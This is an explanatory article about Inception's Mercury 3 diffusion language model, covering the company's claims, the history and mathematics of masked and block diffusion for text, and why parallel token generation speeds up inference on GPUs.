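# Mercury 3, Inception's diffusion language model

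## What is Mercury 3, and what did Inception announce?

Mercury 3 is a large language model released on 19 October 2026 by Inception, a start-up in Redwood City, California. People use it, like other language models, to answer questions, write code and run software agents. Most language models write from left to right, one small piece at a time, but Mercury 3 uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts from rough, noisy output and refines many pieces of it at once. Inception says this makes the model much faster than others of similar ability.

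Inception's announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, makes four main claims. Mercury 3 outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. It generates 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips. Its context window holds one million tokens. It is more than 40 times larger than Inception's first model, Mercury 1, but just as fast. Inception concludes from this growth in size that text diffusion "scales", meaning that larger diffusion models keep getting better, much as larger conventional models have.

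### The terms in the announcement

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a word. *Mercury 2.5*, a page by the testing firm Artificial Analysis about the previous model in the line, equates 260,000 tokens with about 390 A4 pages. By that measure, 1,068 tokens per second is a little over a page and a half every second.

Conventional language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and compute each from all the tokens before it. In the basic method, a 500-token answer takes 500 steps, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. A diffusion model can settle several tokens in one step. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Inception attributes Mercury 3's speed to this parallel work.

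Output speed is the number of tokens a model generates per second for one request. The time a response takes also depends on how many tokens it needs, and that number has grown because many current models, including Mercury 3, are reasoning models. They generate intermediate working before the answer, often with a setting for how much effort to spend. If a model produces 2,000 tokens of working and a 200-token answer, generation takes about two seconds at 1,068 tokens per second and about ten seconds at a fifth of that speed, a difference that a person on the phone would notice.

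The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can handle in one request, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. One million tokens is roughly 1,500 A4 pages by the conversion above, and nearly four times the 260,000 tokens of Mercury 2.5. Separate tests are needed to measure how reliably the model uses a passage in the middle of 1,500 pages.

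### The models in the comparison

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are the small, fast models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, calls them low- and mid-tier models and notes that both companies sell such models cheaply while charging steep premiums for their best ones. Mercury 3 is Inception's flagship, so the announcement compares one company's best model with the budget models of two others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest systems are well ahead of all three. The comparison still makes sense for a buyer who needs quick answers, since that buyer would be choosing among models like Luna and Haiku anyway. Inception also included GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model of the same class from Zhipu.

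Inception's claims about Mercury 3's quality vary in strength. Its announcement opens by saying that the model "outperforms" Luna and Haiku, while the summary a few lines later says it is "on par or better". Stefano Ermon, Inception's chief executive, told Hiner that it was "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models, but it's way faster". Ermon's claim of comparable quality is the mildest and probably the safest to repeat, because Inception ran the launch benchmarks itself. Constantin noted that no outside group had published a test as of the day after the launch.

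### The company

Three computer scientists founded Inception in 2024: Ermon, a professor at Stanford; Aditya Grover of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell. Menlo Ventures' *From the Lab to the Frontier* (2026), an account by the company's lead investor, traces their collaboration back about a decade to a shared laboratory at Stanford. Grover's academic page lists Ermon as his doctoral adviser. After his doctorate, Grover held research posts at Berkeley and Meta before joining UCLA.

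Their academic work bears closely on the product. In a job advertisement on the site of Innovation Endeavors, another of its investors, the company credits Ermon as a co-inventor of three things:

- diffusion models
- flash attention, a faster way to carry out the central computation in most language models
- direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers

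Ermon and his student Yang Song developed one of several lines of work that led to modern image diffusion. Grover co-invented node2vec, which turns the points of a network into lists of numbers that a program can compare, and decision transformers, which choose actions by predicting the next item in a sequence. Kuleshov previously co-founded Afresh Technologies, which makes ordering software for grocers, and was its chief technology officer.

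In November 2025 Inception announced a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures. In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, Ermon listed the other backers as Mayfield, Innovation Endeavors, Databricks Investment, the venture funds of Microsoft and Snowflake, and individuals including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy. ("dLLM" is the company's abbreviation for a diffusion large language model.) The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* also names Nvidia, which makes the chips that Mercury runs on, as a backer.

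### From Mercury to Mercury 3

Inception came out of stealth in February 2025 with Mercury Coder, a model for writing computer code that the company now calls Mercury 1. *Text Generation by Diffusion* describes it as available in small and mini versions. The technical report, *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), followed in June. It explains that the models use the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most autoregressive models, and that Inception trained them to predict multiple tokens in parallel. The novelty is therefore in how the network learns and generates text.

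Inception released an upgraded Mercury alongside its funding news in November 2025. Ermon said it had more parameters, broader training data, new training objectives and a new serving engine, the software that runs a model for customers. Mercury 2 followed on 24 February 2026. In a post that TestingCatalog reproduced, Ermon called it the world's first reasoning diffusion language model. In September, the company released Mercury 2.5 and reported a 40 percent gain in intelligence over Mercury 2. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, it also said that the model was, to its knowledge, the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained, and that a larger one was already in training. Inception released Mercury 3 less than six weeks after Mercury 2.5.

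| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Speed stated by Inception (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | February 2025 | — | over 1,000, on Nvidia H100 chips |
| Mercury 2 | 24 February 2026 | 128,000 | 1,009, on Nvidia Blackwell chips |
| Mercury 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | 260,000 | 1,107, on "widely-available" Nvidia chips |
| Mercury 3 | 19 October 2026 | 1,000,000 | 1,068, on Nvidia chips |

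The stated speed has hardly changed in twenty months, while the models have grown much larger, which is the basis for "just as fast". That would be a considerable achievement on the same hardware, but the hardware has changed. Blackwell chips are a generation newer than the H100 and considerably faster, and Inception does not name the chip used for its last two models. Faster Nvidia chips may be part of the reason a larger model can still run at 1,000 tokens per second.

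Inception told Hiner that it had used swarms of agents running on Mercury 3 to work on improving the model, and that they raised its overall speed by 16 percent on top of what the engineers had achieved. Hiner calls this recursive self-improvement, though he mentions no gain in ability.

Inception claims a threefold rise in intelligence "across a range of standard benchmarks", measured from a separate baseline, Mercury 1 Mini, the smaller of the two original versions. Mini was a coding model without the reasoning step that later Mercury models have. The gain therefore includes whatever reasoning, better data and new training methods contributed, as well as the increase in size.

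Two more specialised products accompany the flagship. Inception tunes Mercury Voice for the very short pauses of spoken conversation, and Mercury Decide sorts large volumes of material into categories.

### Where people can use it, and what Inception has not disclosed

Developers can use Mercury 3 through Inception's programming interface (API) or through three other companies. OpenRouter passes requests on to many models, Baseten hosts models for businesses, and Vercel provides a platform for building web applications. Inception's API follows the conventions of OpenAI's, so a program that already calls an OpenAI model needs little change. Anyone can also try Mercury 3 on Inception's chat page. Larger customers can pay for dedicated capacity and set how long Inception keeps their data.

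Inception has not published Mercury 3's weights, the learned numbers people would need to run the model on their own machines. Outsiders can therefore time only the service as a whole, and cannot tell how much of its speed comes from the model, the serving software or the chips. They also cannot compare Mercury 3 with an autoregressive model of the same size on the same chip.

Inception has also not disclosed how many parameters, or learned numbers, Mercury 3 has. This count is the usual measure of a model's size. The "more than 40x" figure compares total parameters, but Inception gives neither of the two totals. Nor does it give the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token. Many recent models activate only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. The total in such a model can grow fortyfold while the computation for each token grows far less, which would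 make the steady speed easier to explain. It is unknown whether Mercury 3 has this design.

Hiner guesses that the total parameter count is fairly small and that Inception fears an unflattering comparison with larger models. He may be right, but Inception's silence is weak evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts either. Google DeepMind did disclose the size of its own diffusion language model, DiffusionGemma, which it released in June 2026 with 26 billion parameters.

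Inception has said nothing about the training data for Mercury 3 and very little about its architecture. It launched the model without a technical report, although the first Mercury did get one four months after its release. It also published no safety report and no model card, the short document in which developers commonly describe a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Inception promotes Mercury 3 for agents that browse the web and for customer support in regulated businesses. A company considering either use will have to run its own tests to find out how often the model obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page, or how it responds to a request for help with something dangerous.

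### The talks with Nvidia

The main development since the launch is a possible sale of the company. On 20 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions. Sing Tao's (星島日報) *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026) reported that the price of at least $500 million excludes performance bonuses for staff who would move to Nvidia, and that Microsoft had earlier shown interest in a similar deal. Nvidia reportedly wants Inception's technology and staff for Nemotron, its family of open models, which it offers to businesses and governments as an alternative to closed ones.

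The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) also reported that all three founders would be expected to join Nvidia, and that their team might apply diffusion methods to robotics (*消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception*, 2026). Neither company had commented publicly when the reports appeared, and neither had announced a deal by early December.

The outcome could help or hurt users of Mercury 3. If Nvidia put Inception's methods into Nemotron, outsiders might finally be able to download and examine a model of this kind. But Phoenix also reported that it was uncertain whether Mercury would continue as a separate product, and customers who depend on a hosted model have no copy to use if it is discontinued.

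## How does a diffusion language model write text?

Diffusion began as a way to make images. In training, a program takes a picture and mixes random noise into its pixels, a little more at each step, until nothing but noise remains:

noisy image = √α × clean image + √(1 − α) × random noise

The number α starts near 1, where the picture is intact, and falls towards 0. A neural network learns the opposite direction: it predicts the clean picture from a noisy one. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over, taking away some of the noise each time. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain why the process has so many steps: removing a little noise is a much simpler task than producing a finished picture in one go. (Kuleshov is the Inception co-founder.)

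This recipe does not carry over directly to text, because a token cannot change slightly the way a pixel can get slightly brighter. A language model stores each token as its number in a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2, and neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated words. Adding 0.3 to the number for "bridge" gives a number that matches no token. Some researchers got round this by turning each token into a list of continuous values and adding ordinary noise to those. Most current diffusion language models use noise designed for discrete data, which replaces whole tokens.

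### From a general theory to a simple recipe

Jacob Austin and colleagues set out the general theory in 2021 in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*, and researchers usually call their method D3PM. It defines noise with a table that has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the probability that one step of noise turns the row's token into the column's. Different tables give different kinds of noise. One replaces tokens with others drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, an idea that *Absorb and Converge* (2025) traces to slightly earlier work. Another mostly swaps in tokens of similar meaning. A third replaces tokens with a special blank symbol, the mask, which later noise steps leave unchanged. Masking performed best in the 2021 comparison, according to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), and *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) adds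 that the similarity-based tables were harder to tune and less stable.

D3PM also established the method nearly all later models use to remove noise at each step. The network predicts the original text directly, and a formula then combines that prediction with the known amount of noise to produce slightly less noisy text.

Stefano Ermon, now Inception's chief executive, and two colleagues took a different approach in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023). They trained a network to estimate ratios of probabilities. Given the text "the cat sat on the mat", it estimates how many times more or less probable the text would be with "hat" as the last word, and does the same for every other word and every other position. These ratios are enough to reverse the process that adds noise. Earlier attempts fitted the ratios using squared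 error, which does too little to prevent negative estimates, even though a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The new loss, score entropy, contains a logarithmic term that grows without limit as an estimate approaches zero, which keeps the estimates positive.

The resulting model, SEDD, had 25 to 75 percent lower perplexity than earlier diffusion language models and did better than GPT-2 at a similar size. Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens.

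SEDD could use either random-token noise or masking, and its mathematics was difficult. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) kept only the masking and designed the network so that it never predicts a blank or changes a visible token. This simplified the loss to a weighted measure of how well the network fills in the blanks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) reached the same result at Google DeepMind in the same month, in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*. Austin's team had noticed something close to it in 2021, as *Generative Flows on Discrete State-Spaces* (2024) points out, but Sahoo and colleagues note that the observation was in an appendix and that nobody trained with it.

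On a benchmark of a billion words of news text, the published perplexities were at most 76.9 for D3PM, 32.8 for SEDD and 27.0 for Sahoo's model, MDLM, against 22.3 for a comparable autoregressive model. That looks like a triumph of better theory. It was mostly better engineering. When Sahoo and colleagues retrained a model mathematically equivalent to D3PM with a larger vocabulary, a newer network design and more stable code, it scored 28.5. (The original was also somewhat smaller.)

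In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) then scaled masked diffusion up to 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens. Their model, LLaDA, could hold a conversation and came close to Meta's LLaMA 3 of the same size on many tests. They published the whole method, so LLaDA is a good example of how masked diffusion works.

### Training: hide some tokens and predict them

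Training repeats the following steps across a very large collection of text.

1. Take a passage and draw a number t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.25 about a quarter of the passage disappears, and at t = 0.9 nearly all of it.
3. Run the network once over the result. For every masked position, it gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary.
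4. Take the probability it gave to the correct token at each masked position, and add up the negative logarithms. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.
5. Divide the sum by t, and adjust the network's parameters to make the result smaller.

Written as a formula, the loss is

L = E( (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | z) )

where z is the partly masked text, xᵢ is the original token at position i, the sum runs over the masked positions only, and E stands for the average over training passages, values of t and random choices of what to mask.

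BERT, Google's 2018 language model, also learned by filling in masked tokens, but the share of tokens masked was fixed. A network trained only on lightly masked text cannot start writing from a fully masked sequence. Varying t from 0 to 1 trains the network on every stage between fully masked and complete text.

Dividing the loss by t gives those stages equal weight. With eight tokens and t = 0.25, two tokens are masked on average, and dividing their loss by 0.25 gives them the weight of eight. With t = 0.75, six are masked on average, and dividing their loss by 0.75 also gives them the weight of eight.

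### Why this loss is a sound one

An autoregressive model computes the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The usual loss for a language model is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of this product. An autoregressive model can compute it exactly, but a masked diffusion model cannot, because it could reach the same text by revealing the tokens in any order. Its probability for the text is the average over all of those orders, and a text of only eight tokens has 40,320 of them.

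The masked loss avoids the problem. Suppose the model reveals tokens one at a time in random order, and m of the n tokens are still masked. Each of the m is equally likely to come next, so the expected loss for the next token is the sum of the losses on all masked tokens divided by m. Adding these expected losses for every m from n down to 1 gives the expected loss for the whole text. Training can estimate this total by picking one value of m at random and multiplying its expected loss by n, which puts a factor of n/m in front of the sum. Since m/n is the share of tokens masked, n/m is the 1/t in the formula. Nie and colleagues cite a proof that masking exactly m tokens and masking each token with probability t give the same loss on average.

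The masked loss is the average, over all orders, of the negative log-probability of the text. The text's negative log-likelihood is instead the negative logarithm of the average probability. The loss can never be the smaller of the two, because the negative logarithm rises more when a probability falls than it drops when the probability rises by the same amount. Take the two-token text "New York", with made-up numbers. Writing from the left, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.1 and then "York" 0.8, for a product of 0.08. Writing from the right, it gives "York" 0.05 and then "New" 0.4, for a product of 0.02. The average probability is 0.05, and its negative logarithm is 3.00. The average of the two negative logarithms is 3.22. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and reducing the loss lowers the maximum value the negative log-likelihood can have. The two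 are equal when every order gives the text the same probability.

Published perplexities for diffusion models are therefore upper limits, while those for autoregressive models are exact. The comparison of 27.0 with 22.3 may therefore make the autoregressive model look slightly better than it is relative to the diffusion model.

Another consequence is that the network learns to predict in every direction. Autoregressive models often do badly at recalling text backwards, and Nie and colleagues tested this on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA produced the following line correctly 48.8 percent of the time, against 82.7 percent for GPT-4o and 75.9 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. It produced the preceding line correctly 42.4 percent of the time, against 34.3 percent for GPT-4o and 38.0 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. LLaDA's accuracy was nearly even in the two directions, as its training would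 suggest, but its lead on preceding lines was modest and it was much less accurate than the other models on following lines.

To turn the trained network into an assistant, Nie and colleagues kept training it the same way on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers, but masked only tokens in the answers.

### Writing: start from blanks and fill them in

To write an answer, the program puts the prompt in front of a row of masks and works from t = 1 down to t = 0. Each round is a denoising step, and in the basic method it costs one forward pass, meaning one run of the whole network over its input. A step that goes from noise level t to a lower level s has three parts:

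- The network predicts a token for every masked position at once.
- The program reveals each masked token with probability (t − s)/t and leaves it masked with probability s/t.
- Tokens that were already visible stay as they are.

The fraction comes from the way training adds noise. Training masks each token with probability t at level t, and with probability s at the lower level s. Of the tokens masked at level t, a share of s/t should therefore still be masked at level s, and the rest should be revealed. With four equal steps, a masked token's chance of being revealed rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. For a text of eight tokens, the model reveals an average of two per step.

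The operator chooses the number of steps. Using more steps tends to slow generation but improve quality, because the network makes more of its predictions with most of the text already in place. An autoregressive model has no such setting because it takes one step per token.

The operator also has to choose the number of masks before knowing how long the answer will be. Nie and colleagues handled this in their model, LLaDA, by padding short training answers with an end-of-text token. LLaDA learned to fill unneeded places with that token, and the program then deletes the extra tokens.

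Choosing at random which tokens to reveal is correct in theory but wasteful in practice, because it doesn't account for how confident the network is in each prediction. Early on, the network may be nearly certain of one word and have almost no basis for predicting another. Most programs therefore keep the predictions with the highest probability and leave the rest for later. Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion model uses some version of this rule, and that it greatly improves quality. However, the theory above fits this method less closely, because the loss describes a model that reveals tokens in random order.

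### One sentence in four steps

Suppose someone asks why the traffic was so bad this morning, and the model answers in eight tokens, each a whole word. The table shows the version that keeps the two most confident predictions at each step. The answer and percentages are made up for illustration.

| Step | Noise level | Text before the step | Tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0.75 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | "The" (70%), "was" (40%) |
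| 2 | 0.75 to 0.5 | The □ □ was □ □ □ □ | "closed" (60%), "for" (55%) |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.25 | The □ □ was closed for □ □ | "repairs" (80%), "bridge" (50%) |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0 | The □ bridge was closed for □ repairs | "urgent" (45%), "old" (30%) |

The result is "The old bridge was closed for urgent repairs".

At step 1, the network can use only the question. It predicts all eight words, but most of the predictions are uncertain, so the program discards six. It keeps "The" because many answers could start that way. At step 2, the third word could be "road", "bridge" or "tunnel", so the program leaves it blank and keeps "closed" and "for", which fit all three. At step 3, the network can use the words on both sides of the gap to fill it. An autoregressive model would have had to choose "bridge" before writing any of the words after it.

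With random selection, the model might have revealed the second and seventh words in step 1. Those are the two hardest words in the sentence to predict, so the model would have had to build the rest around two guesses.

The example takes four forward passes, where an autoregressive model would need eight. In the last row, the network predicts "old" and "urgent" in the same pass, so neither prediction can depend on the other. These two words are compatible, but words predicted this way can contradict each other. The next section explains how this limits the speed.

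### Block diffusion

Plain masked diffusion has two practical problems. The length of the answer is fixed, and the model can't reuse a key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that let an autoregressive model avoid repeating work. In an autoregressive model, the results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so the program can compute them once and keep them. But in plain masked diffusion, the results for each position depend on every other position, so filling a single blank changes them all, and the program has to recompute them at the next step.

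Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, combined the two methods. Their model divides the text into blocks and writes the blocks in order, from left to right. Within a block, it uses diffusion and can fix several tokens at once. The probability of the text becomes a product over blocks:

log p(text) = Σ log p(block b | all earlier blocks)

A completed block never changes, so the program can store its keys and values and reuse them for every later block. The model can also keep adding blocks until the answer is finished, so its length doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

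Block size sets the balance between autoregression and diffusion. The model is autoregressive when each block is one token, and plain diffusion when a single block covers the whole text. The loss equals the negative log-likelihood at a block size of one and becomes a looser bound on it as the blocks grow.

If the model writes the worked sentence in blocks of four, it has to finish "The old bridge was" before it starts on "closed for urgent repairs", so the later words can no longer help it choose between a bridge and a road. Arriola and Kuleshov's *Set Diffusion* (2026) describes this fixed order as limiting both speed and flexibility, because each block must wait for the one before it and the model cannot easily fill a gap in the middle of a text. Their newer method lets the model write any set of positions instead of left-to-right blocks.

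Training a block model takes more computation than training a plain one. To predict the blanks in one block, the network needs clean copies of all the earlier blocks, so it must process every token twice, once clean and once noisy. Arriola and colleagues joined the clean and noisy copies into one long input and restricted which parts could draw on which, so that the network can process all the blocks in a single pass.

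At a block size of one, the diffusion loss and the autoregressive loss are the same on average, yet the diffusion version trained to a perplexity of 25.6 and the autoregressive version to 22.9. The cause was the random masking, which hides half of the tokens on average. Only hidden tokens contribute to the loss, so each training step gave a noisier signal. Masking every token instead brought the diffusion version to 22.9 as well. For larger blocks, choosing masking rates that reduce this noise narrowed the gap but did not close it.

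Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on whole passages, and they divide the text into blocks only when the model writes.

### Can the model correct itself?

Plain masked diffusion does not revise the tokens it has written, though people often describe diffusion as drafting and revising. Visible tokens are always correct in training, so the network never learns to recognize incorrect ones. When it writes, each token stays fixed once it appears, so a mistake at the first step is as permanent as one in an autoregressive model.

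Nie and colleagues use a selection rule called "low-confidence remasking", which masks again only the uncertain predictions from the current step. The name is confusing because it sounds like revision, but the rule doesn't change tokens fixed at earlier steps.

Researchers have since found several ways to let the model revise fixed tokens. The simplest is to turn some of them back into masks and have the network fill them again, now with more of the surrounding text in place. If the model in the example had fixed "were" at step 1, it could mask that word after "bridge" appeared and replace it with "was". Kuleshov and colleagues measured the effect of remasking with a score that compares generated text with human text, where higher is better. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. With remasking, the score was 0.40 at 1,024 steps and 0.66 at 4,096, against 0.76 for autoregressive generation.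 However, thousands of steps are far too many for a model that has to be fast.

A second way is to return to the random-token noise in Austin's paper, an approach now usually called uniform-state diffusion. The model starts from a string of random words and changes them until they make sense. No blanks mark the unfinished positions, so the model has to treat any token as a possible error and can change any of them at any step. Kuleshov and colleagues say that masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexities, while uniform-state models correct themselves more easily and need fewer steps. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that some methods mix the two kinds of noise for this reason. Extra training can also teach a model to overwrite its own mistakes.

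### Diffusion does not replace the Transformer

Diffusion replaces the left-to-right procedure for learning and writing text. The design of the network, such as a Transformer, is a separate choice. News reports often confuse the two by presenting diffusion as an alternative to the Transformer. The Decoder, for example, wrote that Mercury 2 "replaces the standard transformer architecture".

A language model's network architecture doesn't determine whether it uses autoregression or diffusion. GPT-2 and LLaDA are both Transformers, but GPT-2 is autoregressive and LLaDA uses diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues trained a diffusion model for DNA sequences using a state-space network instead of a Transformer, and compared it with an autoregressive model built on the same kind of network.

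LLaDA's network is very close to LLaMA 3's. The main difference is that it has no causal mask, the rule that stops each position in an autoregressive Transformer from using later ones. (This "mask" is unrelated to the blank symbol.) Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by continuing to train an existing autoregressive Gemma model. Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion can generate text either autoregressively or by diffusion, using the same weights.

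Diffusion has led to some changes in the network. Running the full network at every denoising step takes a lot of computation, so DiffusionGemma and recent Nemotron models divide it in two. A large part processes the finished text once, and a much lighter part runs at each denoising step on the current block. DiffusionGemma also passes some of the network's internal results from one step to the next, whereas a simpler model would keep only the tokens.

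### What is known about Mercury's design

Inception's only technical account of its models is still the 2025 report on Mercury Coder. In it, Khanna and colleagues say they use a Transformer, but that this choice is independent of diffusion. Their method refines an answer from coarse to fine. It extends the one in the SEDD paper by Lou, Meng and Ermon, with changes to the data and computation that let them train at a larger scale. They trained on trillions of tokens from web pages and from curated real and synthetic data. To adapt the model afterwards, for example with human feedback, they used the same techniques as for other language models but replaced the autoregressive loss with a diffusion loss.

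The report's general loss averages the negative log-probability of the clean text over all noise levels, giving each level a weight, γ(t), that the report does not specify. It would be the loss described above if the noise were masking and the weight were 1/t, but the report does not say whether the noise is masking. The report says that the model starts from "random noise", which fits random tokens better than a row of identical blanks, though writers on diffusion use the phrase loosely. The SEDD paper covers both masking and random tokens. The report defines the noisy versions of a text as sequences of tokens, so Mercury Coder at least belongs to the discrete family.

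Kuleshov and colleagues list the main choices behind three families of open models, and the comparison shows how much Inception has kept to itself.

| | Noise | Block size (tokens) | Revision of fixed tokens | Training started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | masking | 32 | remasking, self-correction | scratch |
| DiffusionGemma | random tokens | 256 | built in | an autoregressive Gemma model |
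| Nemotron Diffusion | masking | 16 | remasking, self-correction | autoregressive Mistral and Nemotron models |
| Mercury Coder | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The 2025 report describes a much smaller ancestor of Mercury 3, so applying even its facts to Mercury 3 is an inference. Mercury 3 is very likely still a Transformer, since Inception has built its serving software around that design and has announced no change. It probably also writes in blocks, or has some other way to store its results for the prompt. Otherwise it would have to process a million tokens again at every denoising step on a full context window, which would be hard to do while producing 1,000 tokens per second. Kuleshov and colleagues call block diffusion the mainstream solution for text of varying length, and Kuleshov would know what Inception does.

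It is harder to guess whether Mercury 3 can revise what it has written. In *Mercury-2*, the Microsoft Azure catalogue entry for Mercury 3's predecessor, Inception promises "parallel refinement rather than sequential decoding". That phrase could describe either a model that rewrites its draft or one that only fills in blanks.

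## Why can it run faster on the same chips, and what limits the gain?

Writing the sentence about the bridge in four forward passes takes half as long as writing it in eight only if a pass that fills in two words takes about as long as a pass that writes one. On a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, the two often take about the same time, because the chip spends most of each pass fetching the model's parameters from memory and much less time doing arithmetic with them.

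### Reading the model takes longer than using it

In each pass, a GPU reads every active parameter from memory and uses it in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper et al., 2025) calculates that Nvidia's RTX A6000 chip can do about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model that stores each parameter in two bytes and writes one token at a time for one user needs only about one operation per byte, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Engineers call such work memory-bound. Adding tokens to the pass adds almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point the work is compute-bound, and each extra token adds time.

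For illustration, take a model with 30 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second. (These are round numbers and not an estimate of Mercury 3's size.) One pass takes at least

30 gigabytes ÷ 8,000 gigabytes per second = 3.75 milliseconds

which allows about 267 passes per second. An autoregressive model writes one token per pass, so it can't exceed 267 tokens per second for a single user. A diffusion model that fixes four tokens per pass, on average, could reach 1,067. Both figures are ceilings, since they leave out the arithmetic, the key-value cache and the overhead of the software.

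In practice a diffusion pass does take longer, because it works on a whole block of tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives the gain as a simple ratio:

speed-up = tokens fixed per pass ÷ how many times longer each pass takes

Google DeepMind could measure both quantities cleanly because it made DiffusionGemma from the autoregressive Gemma 4 and ran both on an Nvidia H100. For a single request of 4,096 tokens with a 1,024-token answer, a DiffusionGemma pass handled 256 tokens and kept the GPU busy 3.2 times as long as a one-token Gemma pass. Other overhead takes about a millisecond per pass in both models, which lowers the ratio of total pass times to about 2.8. DiffusionGemma fixed an average of 19.7 tokens per pass across seven benchmarks, so it ran about seven times as fast as Gemma, at 1,456 tokens per second against 204.

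Much of the extra time came from the design of Gemma 4, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 per layer, and the chip has to read all of them. A model that uses all its parameters for every token would avoid this extra reading. If Mercury 3 has experts, producing four tokens per pass would make it less than four times as fast.

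DiffusionGemma also lost some ability compared with Gemma 4. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 69.1 percent and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. DiffusionGemma can still generate one token at a time with the same weights, and it scored 84.2 that way, so most of the loss on this test came from generating by diffusion. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 with diffusion and 71.4 one token at a time, while Gemma 4 scored 77.1, so most of the loss came from the retraining. Google DeepMind attributes the gap partly to a short retraining budget and to a final training stage that deliberately favoured speed, so another diffusion model could do better.

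### Many users can fill the chip without diffusion

An autoregressive service can also use the idle arithmetic, by serving many people in the same pass. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write one token for each person in the batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, wrote 24.1 tokens per second on one H100 when it handled requests one at a time, and a combined 653.5 when it handled 32 together. vLLM, a better serving engine that manages its own batches, raised the total to 13,392.

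Each of the 32 users in the batch gets about 20 of the 653.5 tokens per second, slightly less than a single user had before. Batching lets a provider serve more customers per chip, while diffusion makes each customer's answer arrive sooner. But both use the same spare arithmetic capacity, so a chip already busy with a large batch has little left for diffusion.

Diffusion requests also use up a chip's computing capacity quickly. *Sangam* (Kedia, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with the autoregressive models whose designs they share. Each autoregressive request adds one token to a pass, and the time per pass rose only slowly up to 64 requests. Each diffusion request adds a block of 32 tokens by default, so a few requests saturated the GPU.

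Three studies have compared the two kinds of model on the same hardware, and their results differ on which is faster. Kim and colleagues compared LLaMA 3 with LLaDA, both with 8 billion parameters. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tested Fast-dLLM v2, a block diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, and varied the prompt length, answer length and number of requests on a single Nvidia A800. Google DeepMind's comparison ran Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction, a speed-up method described below.

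| Study | Diffusion tokens fixed per pass | Faster with one request | When the autoregressive model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | about 1 | autoregressive | at every batch size |
| Peng and colleagues, default settings | about 1 | autoregressive | at every batch size |
| Peng and colleagues, several tokens at once | up to about 3 | diffusion | beyond 2 to 4 requests |
| *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* | about 20 | diffusion | from about 32 requests |

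The number of tokens fixed per pass explains most of the disagreement. LLaDA gives its best answers when it takes as many steps as there are tokens, and the first two rows used that setting. Each pass then processes a whole block but fixes only one token on average, so the autoregressive model was bound to be faster. When Peng and colleagues let Fast-dLLM v2 fix every token it predicted with high confidence, its speed rose from 46 to as much as 142 tokens per second, faster than LLaMA. (The table's "about 3" is inferred from that gain.) It lost this lead with more than two simultaneous requests when prompts were about 920 tokens long, and with more than four when they were about 40.

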